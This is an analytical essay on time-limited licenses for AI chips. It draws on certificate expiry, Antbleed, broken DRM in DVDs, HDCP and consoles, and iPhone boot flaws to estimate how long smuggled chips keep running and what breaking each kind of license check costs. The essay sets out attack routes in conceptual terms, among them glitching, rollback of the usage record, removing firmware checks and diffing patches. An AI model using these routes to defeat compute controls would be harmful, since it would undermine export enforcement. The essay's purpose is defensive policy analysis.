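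Langley thought a lasting solution would probably come from certificates valid for only a few days, since a stolen one would soon expire without anyone revoking it. He also described a variant in which the certificate lasts for years but the website must present a recent signed statement that the certificate is still good. In both cases, the website has to keep proving that it should be trusted, and it loses that trust if it stops.

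The industry has slowly moved in this direction. The first edition of its common rules allowed certificates to last 60 months. By 2025 the maximum was 398 days, and that April certificate authorities and browser makers voted to cut it in stages to 47 days. No member voted against the change, though five certificate authorities abstained, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The ballot gave several reasons, including that the facts in a certificate go out of date. The ballot also said that the services that report revocation are unreliable to some degree, whereas validity periods and their enforcement are "incredibly reliable".

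The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* limits certificates issued today to 200 days. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029. Most certificates from Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, already last only 90 days, and it will reduce its maximum to 45 by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

Since January 2026 Let's Encrypt has also offered everyone certificates that last 160 hours, within a few hours of how long Petrie's example chip license runs. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, writes that one reason is that revocation is unreliable. When a certificate's private key is stolen, many users remain exposed until the certificate expires, which can take up to 90 days. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make the short certificates the default, because many website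 operators have not fully automated their renewals. A chip regulator who wanted weekly licenses would face the same obstacle, and would do better to automate renewal before shortening the licenses.

The web is an easier case than chips in one important way. The browser's user wants the check to work, and the attacker usually controls only the network connection, while a chip smuggler controls both the connection and the machine.

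### Mining machines that asked whether to stop

Bitcoin mining machines are closer to AI chips. They are specialized processors that run by the thousand in warehouses, and people steal them. In April 2017 an anonymous website revealed that machines from Bitmain, the dominant manufacturer, contained code for stopping them remotely, which the site named Antbleed. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitmain Can Remotely Shut Down Your Antminer (and Everyone Else's)* reported that an affected machine contacted a Bitmain web address when it came online and again every one to eleven minutes. The machine kept mining if the reply was "true" and stopped if it was "false".

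A machine that got no reply also kept mining. When the news broke, the web address had no server behind it, so queries went unanswered and the machines kept working. The code dated from July 2016, and according to CoinDesk's *Antbleed*, a large mining operator said that Bitmain seemed never to have used it to shut machines down.

The stop command worked on at least some machines. BTCManager's *Feature, Bug or Backdoor?* describes a Canadian miner who set up his own server to send the "false" reply and tried it on his whole farm. Twelve percent of his machines stopped. These were most of the ones made after Bitmain added the code, and he couldn't explain why the rest of that group kept running.

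Bitmain said that the feature was unfinished and was meant to let owners shut down stolen machines. Companies that hosted machines for other people had kept several thousand of them in incidents going back to 2014. But whoever holds a stolen machine also controls its network connection, so the feature would have failed against thieves. Adding a single line was enough to disable it. Bitmain's chief executive, Jihan Wu, told BTCManager that malicious parties could patch the code so easily that it was worthless in its current state.

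The machines also did not verify who had sent the reply, so anyone able to impersonate Bitmain's server could have shut down a lawful owner's machines, even though a thief could keep mining.

Bitmain's programmers had an obvious reason not to make machines stop when they got no reply from the server. With that design, losing the test server would have shut down the affected machines within about eleven minutes. The person who found the code estimated that those machines supplied at least half of the Bitcoin network's computing power. An issuer of chip licenses faces a milder form of this risk. Its own outages could stop lawful users, so it needs to give chips enough allowance to keep running during a failure.

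### How long a chip runs after the decision to stop it

That allowance delays the stop. Suppose each license lasts for a length of running time L, the chip has A left on its current license, and its holder has k more licenses in reserve. If the issuer now decides to sign no more, the chip can still run for

A + kL

In the worst case, the chip has just started a license, so A equals L and the limit is (k + 1)L, or k + 1 weeks with weekly licenses. If the decision comes at a random point in the week, A averages half a week, so the limit averages k + ½ weeks.

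The last column of this table shows how much work a cluster of 10,000 chips could do in the longest case, if each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the speed assumed earlier for Petrie's example license.

| Weekly licenses in reserve (k) | Longest running time | Average running time | Most work by 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 week | 3.5 days | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
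| 4 | 5 weeks | 4.5 weeks | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| 12 | 13 weeks | 12.5 weeks | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations |

After the issuer's decision, the cluster could do about a quarter of a training run at the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations if it had no licenses in reserve. With four in reserve, it could complete one full run, and with twelve, it could complete three.

Even one week may be too long for a larger cluster. A hundred thousand such chips would pass the threshold in under three days, so an issuer would need licenses shorter than three days and no reserve to prevent that. An issuer worried about smaller operations could allow longer licenses or a reserve.

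These are weeks of running time, so a holder who shelves the chips and the spare licenses could do the same work years later.

The issuer has a good reason to let owners hold some licenses in reserve. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, so that owners have time to repair a broken connection or bring in renewals by satellite or on a storage device. A reserve of k weekly licenses lets an owner keep running through an outage of at least k weeks, but it also gives a smuggler up to k + 1 weeks after the issuer refuses to renew. The issuer cannot give time to one without the other, because the chip receives nothing in either case and so cannot distinguish an outage from a refusal.

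Shortening the licenses has a limited effect if the reserve still covers the same number of days. An owner with one weekly license in use and four in reserve can run for up to 35 days without a new one. If the issuer switches to daily licenses but lets the owner keep 28 in reserve, the limit falls only to 29 days. To lower it much further, the issuer has to reduce the number of days the reserve covers.

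Old chips also limit how short the delay can be. With 100 spare fuses and licenses of about 18 days each, a chip with even one license in reserve could run for up to 36 days after the decision.

The delays in the table start from the issuer's decision, which may come late. A smuggler can file false applications and keep receiving licenses until an inspection finds the chips missing. Langley described a similar problem on the web in his 2014 post on ImperialViolet. An attacker who takes control of a website can get new certificates for it, moving from one authority to the next as the real owners have the old ones revoked. If a fraud goes unnoticed for six months, the smuggler can use the chips for those six months plus the delay in the table.

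### Keeping the reserve small

An attacker on the web could already save an authority's signed statement that a certificate was still good and present it after the certificate was revoked. These statements typically stayed valid for only several days, which limited the damage.

In the firmware design, licenses are files that an owner can request ahead of time, so an owner who expects to be refused new ones has a reason to hoard them. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, suggests that regulators require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licenses before signing more.

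How much running time a holder can stockpile depends on what the chip reports. Suppose the issuer signs the next weekly license only when the chip reports that it has started the last one. The firmware starts a license only after the previous one has run out or been lost in a restart, so the holder can have at most one license running and one waiting, or two weeks in total. If the chip also reports its meter reading and the issuer waits until only one day remains, the limit drops to eight days. But a lawful owner then has only one day each week to renew, and a weekend outage could stop the chips.

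Proof of use depends on the chip's key staying secret. Someone who extracted the key could sign false reports of use and stockpile licenses for that chip.

Nonces prevent a chip's holder from collecting licenses far in advance. In Petrie's security-block design, however, the holder can build up a reserve on the chip itself, because each new license adds to the allowance already there. If the holder of a chip with weekly licenses renewed every hour for a day, and the issuer's server signed every request, the chip would end the day with enough allowance for nearly six months of work. Unplugging the chips to smuggle them would erase this reserve.

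The remedy is to cap the allowance, so that the block never lets it rise above, say, one week. Petrie's rules for his blocks do not include a cap, but adding one looks simple. It would do little for the firmware design, where spare licenses can be stored in files until the chip needs them. A cap works well when combined with nonces, though the holder could still get one signed answer and save it until the old allowance ran out, for a total of two weeks. If the block also discards any nonce that goes unanswered for an hour, the chip can run for at most one week and one hour after the decision.

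With a cap, the issuer can also ask for frequent renewals without leaving lawful owners exposed to outages. If the cap is two weeks, an owner with weekly licenses and one in reserve may have only one week left when an outage begins, while an owner who tops up daily will always have about 13 days. A smuggler gets about two weeks either way, so daily top-ups seem clearly better, provided renewal is automatic.

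### When the license check itself fails

Every limit above depends on the chip counting its use and stopping at zero. Cutting the cable does not affect that, but tampering with the chip might. In his firmware paper, Petrie lists two such attacks separately from the theft or reuse of licenses. In the first, the attacker runs the chip in a way that avoids the comparison between the meter and the allowance. In the second, the comparison works, but the attacker has disabled the mechanism that halts the chip. For the first, he suggests tying the comparison to operations that the chip must perform often and that are difficult to turn off. For the second, he says only that the defense will depend on the implementation.

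Pay television had this problem too. A genuine card would shut down if it received the order, so a blocker kept the order from reaching it. But after one operator's master keys leaked, enthusiasts wrote software that replaced the card, and Anderson notes that they could make it ignore the order. Requiring regular permission to keep working would have defeated the blocker but not the software, because the enthusiasts could have left out an expiry date as easily as they left out the off switch.

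## How single breaks became permanent unlocks in consumer devices

The pay-television software kept working because its developers had left out the code that carried out the operator's commands. Many other consumer devices stayed unlocked after a single break for different reasons, and whether an expiry date would have helped depends on the reason. Some attackers obtained a secret that every device shared. Others found a mistake in code that nobody could replace, or removed the check from a program and gave the modified version away. For each case, the question is what would have happened at the end of the month if the maker had also required a new license every month.

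### A secret that every device shares

The electronics industry introduced the DVD in 1996. According to *Copyright and DRM*, Hollywood refused to release its best films on it without copy protection, so the designers added the Content Scramble System (CSS) at the last minute. CSS encrypted the film on the disc, and every licensed player contained everything needed to decrypt it. The keys were 40 bits long to comply with American export rules, but poor design reduced their effective length to 16 bits. At a thousand guesses a second, an attacker could try every 16-bit key in about a minute, compared with about 35 years for every 40-bit key.

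In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, worked out the DVD encryption algorithm and released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The industry's lawyers won injunctions against people who posted it, but it then appeared on foreign websites, on T-shirts and in songs. Norway prosecuted Johansen, but the courts acquitted him.

Monthly licenses for DVD players would not have reversed the DeCSS break. A disc pressed in 1998 had to play in every licensed player, so the studios could not change the encryption on discs they had already sold. (Blu-ray's designers later made it possible to block compromised players from playing new discs.) DeCSS also produced unencrypted video files, which play on equipment that does not check for a license.

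Makers of DVD players had a commercial reason to build weak ones. Region codes stopped a disc bought in one part of the world from playing in another, and customers preferred players that let them turn the codes off. According to Anderson, every manufacturer wanted to sell the second most insecure player on the market, so that customers would be happy and Hollywood would be angry with another company. A chip maker whose customers dislike licenses would have a similar incentive to enforce them weakly.

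High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) protects video on the cable between a player and a television. Computer scientist Edward Felten explained how it works in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*. Each device has a public number and a private number. A central authority computes the private number from the public one, using a master key that only the authority is supposed to know. When two devices connect, they exchange public numbers, and each combines the other's public number with its own private one. If both private numbers came from the authority, the devices get the same result and can use it to encrypt the video.

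In a simplified version that uses multiplication, the master key is 7, the player's public number is 3 and the television's is 5. Their private numbers are 7 × 3 = 21 and 7 × 5 = 35. The player computes 21 × 5, the television computes 35 × 3, and both get 105. Anyone who learns the master key can work out every private number, and then eavesdrop on any connection or build a device that passes as licensed.

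In the toy version, the owner of one player could find the master key by dividing 21 by 3. The real HDCP master key could not be found so easily from one device, but Felten notes that Crosby and colleagues had shown in 2001 how to reconstruct it from a modest number of devices. In September 2010 someone posted the master key online, and Intel, whose subsidiary ran the scheme, confirmed it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*.

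An expiry date in each device's credentials would not have helped, because anyone with the master key can make new credentials with any date. Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) describes the leak as effectively killing the first version of HDCP. A redesigned second version replaced it, but the old private keys were built into televisions and players that people already owned.

The HDCP break seems to have done much less practical damage than the break of CSS, the encryption on DVDs. A CSS break could spread as software, but *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a report that using the HDCP key required custom hardware. Felten expected mainstream manufacturers to keep buying HDCP licenses, and Intel said it would consider legal action against anyone who sold an unauthorized device. Having to build hardware would do little to deter a state that wanted to run a warehouse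 of AI chips, though it deters people who want to copy a film at home.

### The PlayStation 3's signing key

Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006 and was not broken into for four years. In *Console Hacking 2010* (2010), bushing, marcan and colleagues, a group of four hobbyists called fail0verflow, reported that the first iPhone was broken into after 11 days, Nintendo's Wii after one month and Microsoft's Xbox 360 after twelve months. They explained that the PlayStation 3 lasted longer because Sony let owners install the Linux operating system, which was what many hobbyists broke into consoles to do. The console was broken into about a year after Sony withdrew that option.

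They then showed that Sony had given away its signing key through its own signatures. To sign a file, Sony needed a short number computed from the file, *e*, the secret signing key, *k*, and a random number, *m*, chosen for that signature alone. The signature consists of two numbers. One is R, which depends only on *m*, and the other is

S = (e + kR) / m

Anyone with the signed file knows e, R and S. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, so a single signature does not reveal the key. But Sony used the same *m* every time. Two signatures then give two equations with the same two unknowns, and ordinary algebra solves them. (An issuer of chip licenses, which might sign billions of messages a day, would have to avoid this mistake in all of them.)

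Hobbyists could now sign their own firmware, and the PlayStation 3 would accept it as Sony's. GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus* reported in 2012 that, for a while, owners had been able to unlock any PlayStation 3 on the market with a file on a memory stick.

Sony recovered better than one might expect. It released new firmware that changed its keys and blacklisted the signatures that the hobbyists' tools produced. It also encrypted new games with keys that the old firmware lacked, barred hacked consoles from its online network, and changed the hardware in later consoles. By 2012 the pirate firmware ran only on consoles still at version 3.55 or below, and GamesIndustry.biz wrote that the vast majority of active consoles had probably moved past that version.

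If Sony had also required monthly licenses, consoles already running pirate firmware would have stayed open, because its developers would have left out the license check. Lawful owners would have had to install Sony's new firmware within about a month, which would have made the leaked key useless on their consoles and left pirates with fewer old consoles to buy second-hand. But an owner who wanted the pirate firmware could still have installed it instead of Sony's, even after the license ran out, because an expired console has to accept firmware updates to work again.

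The recovery also depended on a key that Sony could not change. A PlayStation 3 unused since 2006 still had to be able to read the latest update, so every update had to begin with a layer that the original console could decrypt. The key to that layer leaked in 2012, which let hackers read whatever Sony sent out, including the keys to new games. It was not a signing key, and it did not let anyone make firmware for up-to-date consoles.

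Before the leak, playing new games on old firmware took repeated work. A group that sold a USB device called TrueBlue for this purpose depended on somebody extracting the keys from Sony's recent updates. After the leak, anyone with enough skill could start from a published key. GamesIndustry.biz observed that Sony could protect new keys with as many further layers as it liked, but the first layer would always be open. Replacing keys regularly works only if the attacker cannot read the new keys on their way to the device.

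The difference between reading firmware and signing it also matters for a reported PlayStation 5 leak. Someone posted the console's ROM keys on December 31, 2025, according to Notebookcheck. These keys are fixed in the processor, so Sony could replace them only in consoles it has not yet made. The headline of IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak* overstates what the leak allows. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* explains that the keys would help people decrypt and study the console's startup software but would not unlock the console by themselves. Tom's Hardware, Notebookcheck and TechSpot all relied on the same blog, the CyberSec Guru, and Sony does not appear to have confirmed the leak, so for now it is weak evidence of a permanent unlock.

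### Startup code that nobody can replace

Secure boot begins with a program in read-only memory, so a mistake in that program lasts as long as the chip. In 2018 researchers disclosed such a mistake in the first Nintendo Switch, which had an Nvidia processor. Nintendo could correct it only in consoles that had not yet left the factory. Buyers learned to identify the early "unpatchable" units, which became sought after on the second-hand market, IBTimes UK reports. The Wii had a similar history, and bushing and colleagues count 30 million of the 73 million Wiis as having vulnerable startup code. If a batch of AI chips had a known flaw of this kind, smugglers would presumably look for that batch.

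The best-documented case is checkm8, which a researcher known as axi0mX published in September 2019. It relied on a mistake in the startup code of Apple's A5 through A11 processors, used in the iPhone 4S through the iPhone X. Writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software flaws, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion concluded that the only sure remedy was to replace the device.

Apple's newest phones already had corrected code, but the company was still selling the iPhone 8, which lacked it. Securing that phone would have required a redesigned processor. In *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), Trail of Bits considered this unlikely because Apple had not released a corrected iPhone 4 after a similar flaw in 2010. In June 2026 a security firm published a comparable flaw in the next two generations of processors, the A12 and A13, according to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips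 Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026).

A monthly license would not have stopped checkm8 from working. The flaw gives an attacker control before any of Apple's updatable software starts, so the attacker can start a version with the license check removed. Requiring the latest firmware at each renewal would help against a flaw in the firmware itself, but not against checkm8, which no firmware update can fix.

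But checkm8 did not open the whole phone, because the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, still protected the owner's data from anyone without the passcode. People who use the current checkm8 jailbreak on an iPhone 8 or X have to turn the passcode off, according to iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026).

This gives some support to putting a chip's license check in a separate security processor, though the comparison is imperfect. The Enclave can protect the data because the data is unreadable without keys that the Enclave holds. A license check similarly has to withhold something the chip can't work without. If the security processor only sends the main firmware a message that the license has expired, an attacker who controls the firmware can ignore it. Petrie's security blocks avoid this by making each check part of a circuit that the chip needs for its calculations.

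### How repeating a break becomes routine

Software altered with checkm8 runs only until the phone restarts, when the startup code performs its usual checks and loads Apple's version again. Hobbyists call a jailbreak tethered if the phone cannot start without a computer attached. With a semi-tethered jailbreak, the phone starts normally but locked, and the owner must connect it to a computer to unlock it again. An untethered jailbreak survives a restart without a computer.

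So the owner of an iPhone X has to repeat the break, much as supporters of expiring licenses want to make chip smugglers do. *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* (Schneier, 2019) quoted an early news article predicting that an ordinary person would find checkm8 extremely difficult to use, since it supplied only the way in and not a finished jailbreak. But Trail of Bits expected a community project to supply the rest.

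Trail of Bits was right. In August 2026, almost seven years after the flaw became public, iClarified was still recommending a free tool that uses it. Finding the flaw took rare skill, but an owner can repeat the break by connecting the phone to a computer with a cable and running the tool, which has to be repeated after each restart.

Jailbreaks for newer iPhones, by contrast, depend on flaws in updatable firmware, which Apple can repair. As of August 2026, public jailbreaks for the iPhone 12 through 15 worked only up to iOS 17.3.1, and the iPhone 16 and 17 had none. Apple stops signing old versions, so an owner who has updated usually cannot go back. Jailbreaking an updated phone requires finding new flaws, which may take as much work as finding the last ones. An owner can avoid this by never updating, but a license issuer could prevent that on lawful chips by requiring current firmware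 at each renewal.

The original argument for expiring licenses put an attacker's total effort at C × T/P, which charges the full cost C of a break for every license period. If only the first break costs C and each repeat costs a smaller amount c, the total for one chip is

C + c × (T/P − 1)

Suppose that finding a flaw takes 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work, and that repeating the break takes ten minutes. Over three years of monthly licenses, the attacker would repeat the break 35 times, adding less than six hours. If every break took 2,000 hours, the attacker would need 72,000 hours.

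Having to repeat the break matters more when there are many chips. Opening 10,000 chips once a month for three years means 360,000 operations. At ten minutes each, that is 60,000 hours, or about ten technicians working full time for the three years. Someone who can afford 10,000 AI chips can afford ten technicians, and might well automate the work.

| License period | Time per repeat | Technicians needed for 10,000 chips |
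|---|---|---|
| One month | 10 minutes | 10 |
| One week | 10 minutes | 43 |
| One month | 10 hours | 600 |

Shortening the license from a month to a week therefore helps less than making the break slow to repeat. Ten minutes of work with a cable on each chip would not be a serious burden even every week, but ten hours of delicate work on each chip every month would be, especially if some chips did not survive it.

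These figures also assume that each repeat of the break lasts only one license period. A break like checkm8 lasts until the device restarts, and a server can run for months between restarts. If altered firmware ignores the license, the chip keeps working after the expiry date.

### Programs with the check removed

Software companies were already trying expiring licenses in 1981, when Anderson worked for a firm that sold stock control systems to shops. Every few months the program displayed a fault number and asked the customer to call technical support. The number was an encrypted form of the license's serial number, and if the caller was the right customer, the firm gave out a password that kept the system running for another few months. Anderson writes in *Copyright and DRM* that a customer who understood the mechanism could easily have defeated it. In practice it worked well, because the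 person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk who made the call.

Some home computer users, by contrast, removed copy protection from their software. They used debuggers, tools for examining a program as it runs, to find each place where the program called its copy protection and delete the call. They competed to put the unprotected version online as soon as possible after a product's launch. Even people who had paid often preferred these versions, because they were easier to back up and often more reliable. Deleting an expiry check is no harder than deleting any other check, so these users could have removed the password check from 1981 too. Newer protections for games, such as Denuvo, are designed to make the deletion slow and laborious.

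Some companies supplied a dongle, a small device that plugged into the computer. Most programs only checked for the dongle's response, and a hobbyist could delete the check. A few expensive dongles carried out an essential part of the program's computation, so the program did not work if the call to the dongle was deleted. Anderson concludes that hobbyists will eventually break the protection unless the vendor puts critical code where users cannot copy it.

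Consoles and phones add another obstacle, because they run only signed code. Deleting the license check from a signed program changes the file and invalidates its signature. The signing key and the startup flaw were so valuable because they let a device run software from which somebody else had removed the check. After one such break, the edited software costs nothing to copy, and every device with the same weakness will run it. Petrie's firmware design is exposed in the same way, since its license check is part of the firmware. A check built into the silicon is not, because an attacker would have to alter each chip physically.

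### Copied films and unlocked machines

Supporters of expiring licenses are right to give little weight to the breaking of DVD encryption, because a decrypted film needs no further permission from the studio, while an AI chip is valuable for work it has yet to do. The same is true of HDCP for recorded video, but its leaked master key is still a fair warning against letting a single secret create any number of valid credentials.

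Consoles and phones are a much closer match to AI chips. Their owners also wanted them for future use, and the devices checked their software every time they started. They stayed unlocked because attackers could replace or bypass the code that did the checking. An AI chip with its license check bypassed would keep running after the license expired, as a hacked PlayStation 3 would have. The owner's need to keep computing helps the issuer only while the check works.

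Console makers could get owners to update more easily than a chip license issuer could. Sony could withhold new games and online play from people who stayed on old firmware, which gave most owners a good reason to update. A company with smuggled AI chips mostly runs its own software, so although it might want the chip maker's latest drivers, it could probably manage with old ones for years.

But no console had anything like Petrie's thousands of separate checks in the silicon. The console record is strong evidence against relying on a license check in firmware, but much weaker evidence about hardware like this, which nobody has yet built or attacked.

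A model trained on AI chips resembles a copied film. It is a file, so the cluster's owner can copy it and run it on any suitable chips, including ones that need no license. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips with twelve weekly licenses in reserve could complete three training runs at the EU's threshold after the issuer had decided to stop them. The issuer could then keep those chips from training a fourth model by refusing to renew their licenses, but the first three would remain in use.

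## Which attacks a renewal deadline ends, and which it leaves in place

An attacker can target a single license, the record of used licenses, the meter, the firmware or the license check. The gain may last for one license period, until the holder installs a repair, or for the life of the chip, depending mostly on which of these fails. Petrie works through such a list in his firmware paper and would prioritize attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. So it also matters whether a method that works on one chip works on others.

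### How long each break lasts

An attacker gains least from a single license that the issuer should not have signed. A smuggler who gets one with a false application can run one chip until the allowance runs out, and then has to fool the issuer again. If the smuggler could edit device IDs, 10,000 chips could share that license, but they would all still stop when it ran out. For chips without a fixed ID, Petrie suggests that each chip generate a random one and keep it in secure memory.

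Some attacks on the license check are equally short-lived. A sudden change in the supply voltage, or a laser pulse, can make a circuit produce an error, and an attacker might use such a glitch to get the chip to accept a forged license. The chip can then do only the work that one license allows, and the attacker needs another successful glitch at the next renewal. In his paper on security blocks, Petrie notes that glitches are usually unreliable even against a single mechanism. Expiring licenses work best against attacks like this, which are difficult every time.

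An attacker who restores the record of used licenses to an earlier state gains much more, because one genuine license then works again and again. The attacker must still act at every deadline, but can replay the same license each time. An update may fix the weakness if it is in the firmware, but if the chip keeps the record in ordinary flash memory that anyone can rewrite, the weakness lasts as long as the chip. The method works on every chip with the same kind of memory, though the attacker needs one genuine license for each chip.

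Tampering with the meter stretches a license. If the count stops completely, a license for one week lasts until the chip next loses power, because in Petrie's firmware design the allowance disappears at that point. The holder then needs another genuine license. Petrie notes that if the firmware compares several clocks to detect this, a mismatch has to cost the holder something, such as the rest of the allowance. Otherwise an attacker could keep trying until the readings agreed. (A lawful owner with a faulty meter would lose the allowance too.)

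A flaw in signed firmware affects every chip that runs the same version, and it lasts until the holder installs a patch. If the flaw lets an attacker remove the license check, the holder no longer needs licenses or patches, and the chip stays unlocked for the rest of its life. Some breaks of this kind last only until the next restart, though, as a tethered jailbreak does.

An attacker could also alter the chip itself. Specialists use focused ion beams to cut and rewire individual circuits. A successful change to the license check would be permanent, but it would unlock only that chip.

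| What the attacker defeats | How long the gain lasts | Does it spread to other chips? |
|---|---|---|
| One license, by fraud or a glitch | One license period | No |
| Record of used licenses | Until a repair, or for the life of the chip if its memory is at fault | Yes, but each chip needs one genuine license |
| Meter, by altering its wiring | Until the chip next loses power | No |
| A flaw in signed firmware | Until the holder installs a repair | Yes, to chips that can run the same version |
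| License check, by removing it from the firmware | Life of the chip | Yes, to chips with the same flaw |
| License check, by altering the silicon | Life of the chip | No |

By itself, the deadline ends only the gain from a single license. It can also help against firmware flaws, if the need for a new license makes the holder install the repair. (The table leaves out theft of the issuer's signing key, which would license any chip without an attack on the chip at all.)

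### Making holders install repairs

CNAS argued that when someone finds a flaw, users of its proposed security module "would have no choice but to update to patched versions". The issuer could enforce this by renewing licenses only for chips that attest to current firmware, but a holder could keep using the old firmware until its existing licenses ran out. With weekly licenses, a holder with four in reserve beyond the current one could delay the update for up to five weeks.

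A lawful owner would then have to install the repair, and so would a smuggler who depends on genuine licenses obtained under a false name. Console makers could not make people who stayed offline do the same. But the smuggler's chip still has the flaw until the deadline, and if the smuggler can use it to remove the license check in those five weeks, the repair comes too late. CNAS's claim holds only for chips whose holders have not already bypassed the security module.

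An expired license doesn't repair the chip either. Petrie warns that if the manufacturer releases one version with a vulnerability, owners of chips last updated before that release could exploit it indefinitely. Rollback protection wouldn't stop them, because it blocks only versions below the chip's own counter. Suppose a smuggled chip's license expires while the chip is running version 5. Over the next two years, the manufacturer releases versions 6, 7 and 8, and someone discovers a serious flaw in version 7. Lawful chips have moved on to version 8 and can't go back. The smuggled chip can still install version 7, which has a valid signature and is newer than anything the chip has run.

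A smuggler with a warehouse of expired chips therefore has a reason to keep them, because the manufacturer could make a mistake in any new release. The chips lose value in the meantime, since newer ones do the same work faster and use less electricity. But a chip unlocked after a year could still be useful, so Petrie's advice to test every release thoroughly before signing it seems right.

A security update can help attackers who don't install it, because comparing the code before and after the update often leads them to the flaw it repairs. In *Protecting your software updates*, Coppens, De Sutter and De Bosschere tested standard comparison tools on three security repairs and one change of algorithm. In three of the four cases, the best tool with the right settings ruled out more than 99.98% of the irrelevant instructions. In the fourth, the update file contained almost nothing except the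 repair, so an attacker could read it directly. A smuggler whose chips run old firmware might therefore learn about a flaw in them from the update that fixes it.

Rohlf expected patching to be harder for governed chips than for ordinary software, even with online licensing, because the adversary holds the device. No update could repair a flaw in the security blocks Petrie proposes, just as none could repair the startup code that checkm8 exploits. He would wire the issuer's verification key into the circuit so that nobody, including the issuer, can replace it. A license check in firmware is easier to repair but also easier to remove. A designer could use both and put whatever is likely to need changing in firmware.

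Renewal makes some cheating visible, because a chip that has escaped its license check no longer needs licenses, and the issuer can notice when its requests stop. Sellers of prepaid electricity look for the same sign, since a customer who bypasses the meter stops buying credit. Mawson (2026) reports in *City Power’s electricity theft crackdown faces data problem* that Johannesburg's utility audited 40,000 customers who had switched to prepaid electricity but were not buying any. Experts warned that without audits, purchase data cannot distinguish theft from legitimate changes.

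The utility at least knows its customers' addresses, whereas the issuer of chip licenses may not know where the chips are. The issuer also cannot tell a smuggled chip from a broken one or a spare on a shelf. A careful smuggler could even keep requesting licenses that the chips no longer need.

### Thousands of checks and one shared flaw

Attackers usually have an advantage over defenders of computer systems because they need to succeed only once. Petrie argues that his security blocks reverse this for chips by requiring thousands of successes.

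This is persuasive for attacks that deal with the blocks one at a time. If, for illustration, an attacker could disable a block cleanly 999 times out of 1,000, the chance of getting through 1,000 blocks without a mistake would be about 37%, and for 10,000 blocks it would be about 1 in 22,000. In practice the attacker may not need a perfect result, since chips can often run with some faulty sections switched off. But the physical work is harder than it was on older chips. Petrie notes that the smallest features on current AI chips are finer than most common ion-beam tools can resolve. He also proposes putting the security transistors right next to the circuits they control, so that a slip would ruin both.

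A voltage glitch can disturb the whole chip, so a single attack could hit every block at once. To counter this, Petrie would have the blocks run their checks at different, random times and add detectors that wipe a block's allowance when they sense a glitch. His argument depends on the blocks behaving independently, and these measures make them more independent.

Identical blocks share every design flaw. If the circuit that verifies signatures mishandles some unusual input, one message opens all 10,000 blocks on the chip, and the same trick works on every other chip of that model. Having many blocks also doesn't help if the designers leave a path through the chip that no block controls. An attacker could then rewrite a workload to use only the unguarded circuits, which Petrie calls an execution bypass. The rewritten software would cost nothing to copy and would work for the life of the chips.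 Petrie proposes auditing the finished layout to confirm that several blocks guard every route.

Protection against shared mistakes depends on how many different designs the blocks have. Petrie's plan helps here because it mixes several kinds of block and uses several physical layouts of the main one. Suppose a chip has 2,500 blocks of each of four designs, and each design has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that opens all its copies. An attacker must open all four designs, because 2,500 working blocks are enough to stop the chip. If the flaws are independent, the chance that an attacker can do this is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 625, compared with 1 in 5 for a single design.

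The designs would probably not be fully independent, because the same engineers might draw them with the same software and connect them to the same power supply. If something all four share has a 5% chance of being flawed, the overall risk stays above 5% no matter how many designs there are. A saboteur at the design company could also weaken every block. To address this, Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and imaging them to check that they match the approved design.

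Thousands of blocks seem to reverse the attacker's advantage in physical attacks, but a logical flaw could restore it. The main defense against such a flaw is to vary the designs, which requires much more engineering from the chip company than copying one block 10,000 times.

### The cost of opening 10,000 chips

Rohlf's standard is that the cost of an attack should at best grow in proportion to the number of chips, and he explained it by comparing two cases. If every chip contains the same memory error and the error lets an attacker run any code, the attack is very cheap, because one program works on all of them. The cost could be much higher if the attacker has to use custom hardware to extract a different secret key from each chip.

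His standard concerns the number of chips, while supporters of expiring licenses rely on the number of renewals. The earlier formula for repeating a break covered a single chip. An illustrative version for many chips is:

cost = F + N(c + nr)

Here F is the work of finding the break, N is the number of chips, c is the one-time work on each chip, and r is the work on each chip at each of n renewals. The table shows the result for 10,000 chips over a year of weekly renewals if finding the break takes 2,000 hours. All the inputs are invented.

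| Kind of break | Work per chip, once (c) | Work per chip per renewal (r) | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, permanent | 10 minutes | None | 3,700 hours |
| Software, repeated automatically | 10 minutes | Almost none | 3,700 hours |
| Software, repeated by hand | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 264,000 hours |
| Physical, permanent | 40 hours | None | 402,000 hours |

Half an hour of work per chip at each renewal adds 260,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 130 people. If a script can do the same job over the network, it adds almost no work, and the expiring license is hardly more trouble for the attacker than a permanent unlock would be.

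The physical break takes the most work of any attack in the table, even though nobody has to repeat it on the same chip. It takes 40 hours per chip, while a year of half-hour repeats would take 26. A designer who can make each chip slow to open therefore gets much of the benefit that renewal was supposed to provide, even if the break is permanent.

A permanent software break fails Rohlf's standard badly. It takes about 20 hours per chip for 100 chips, most of it spent finding the flaw, but only 22 minutes per chip for 10,000. The time for the physical break falls only from 60 hours per chip to 40, so a large smuggler has little advantage over a small one.

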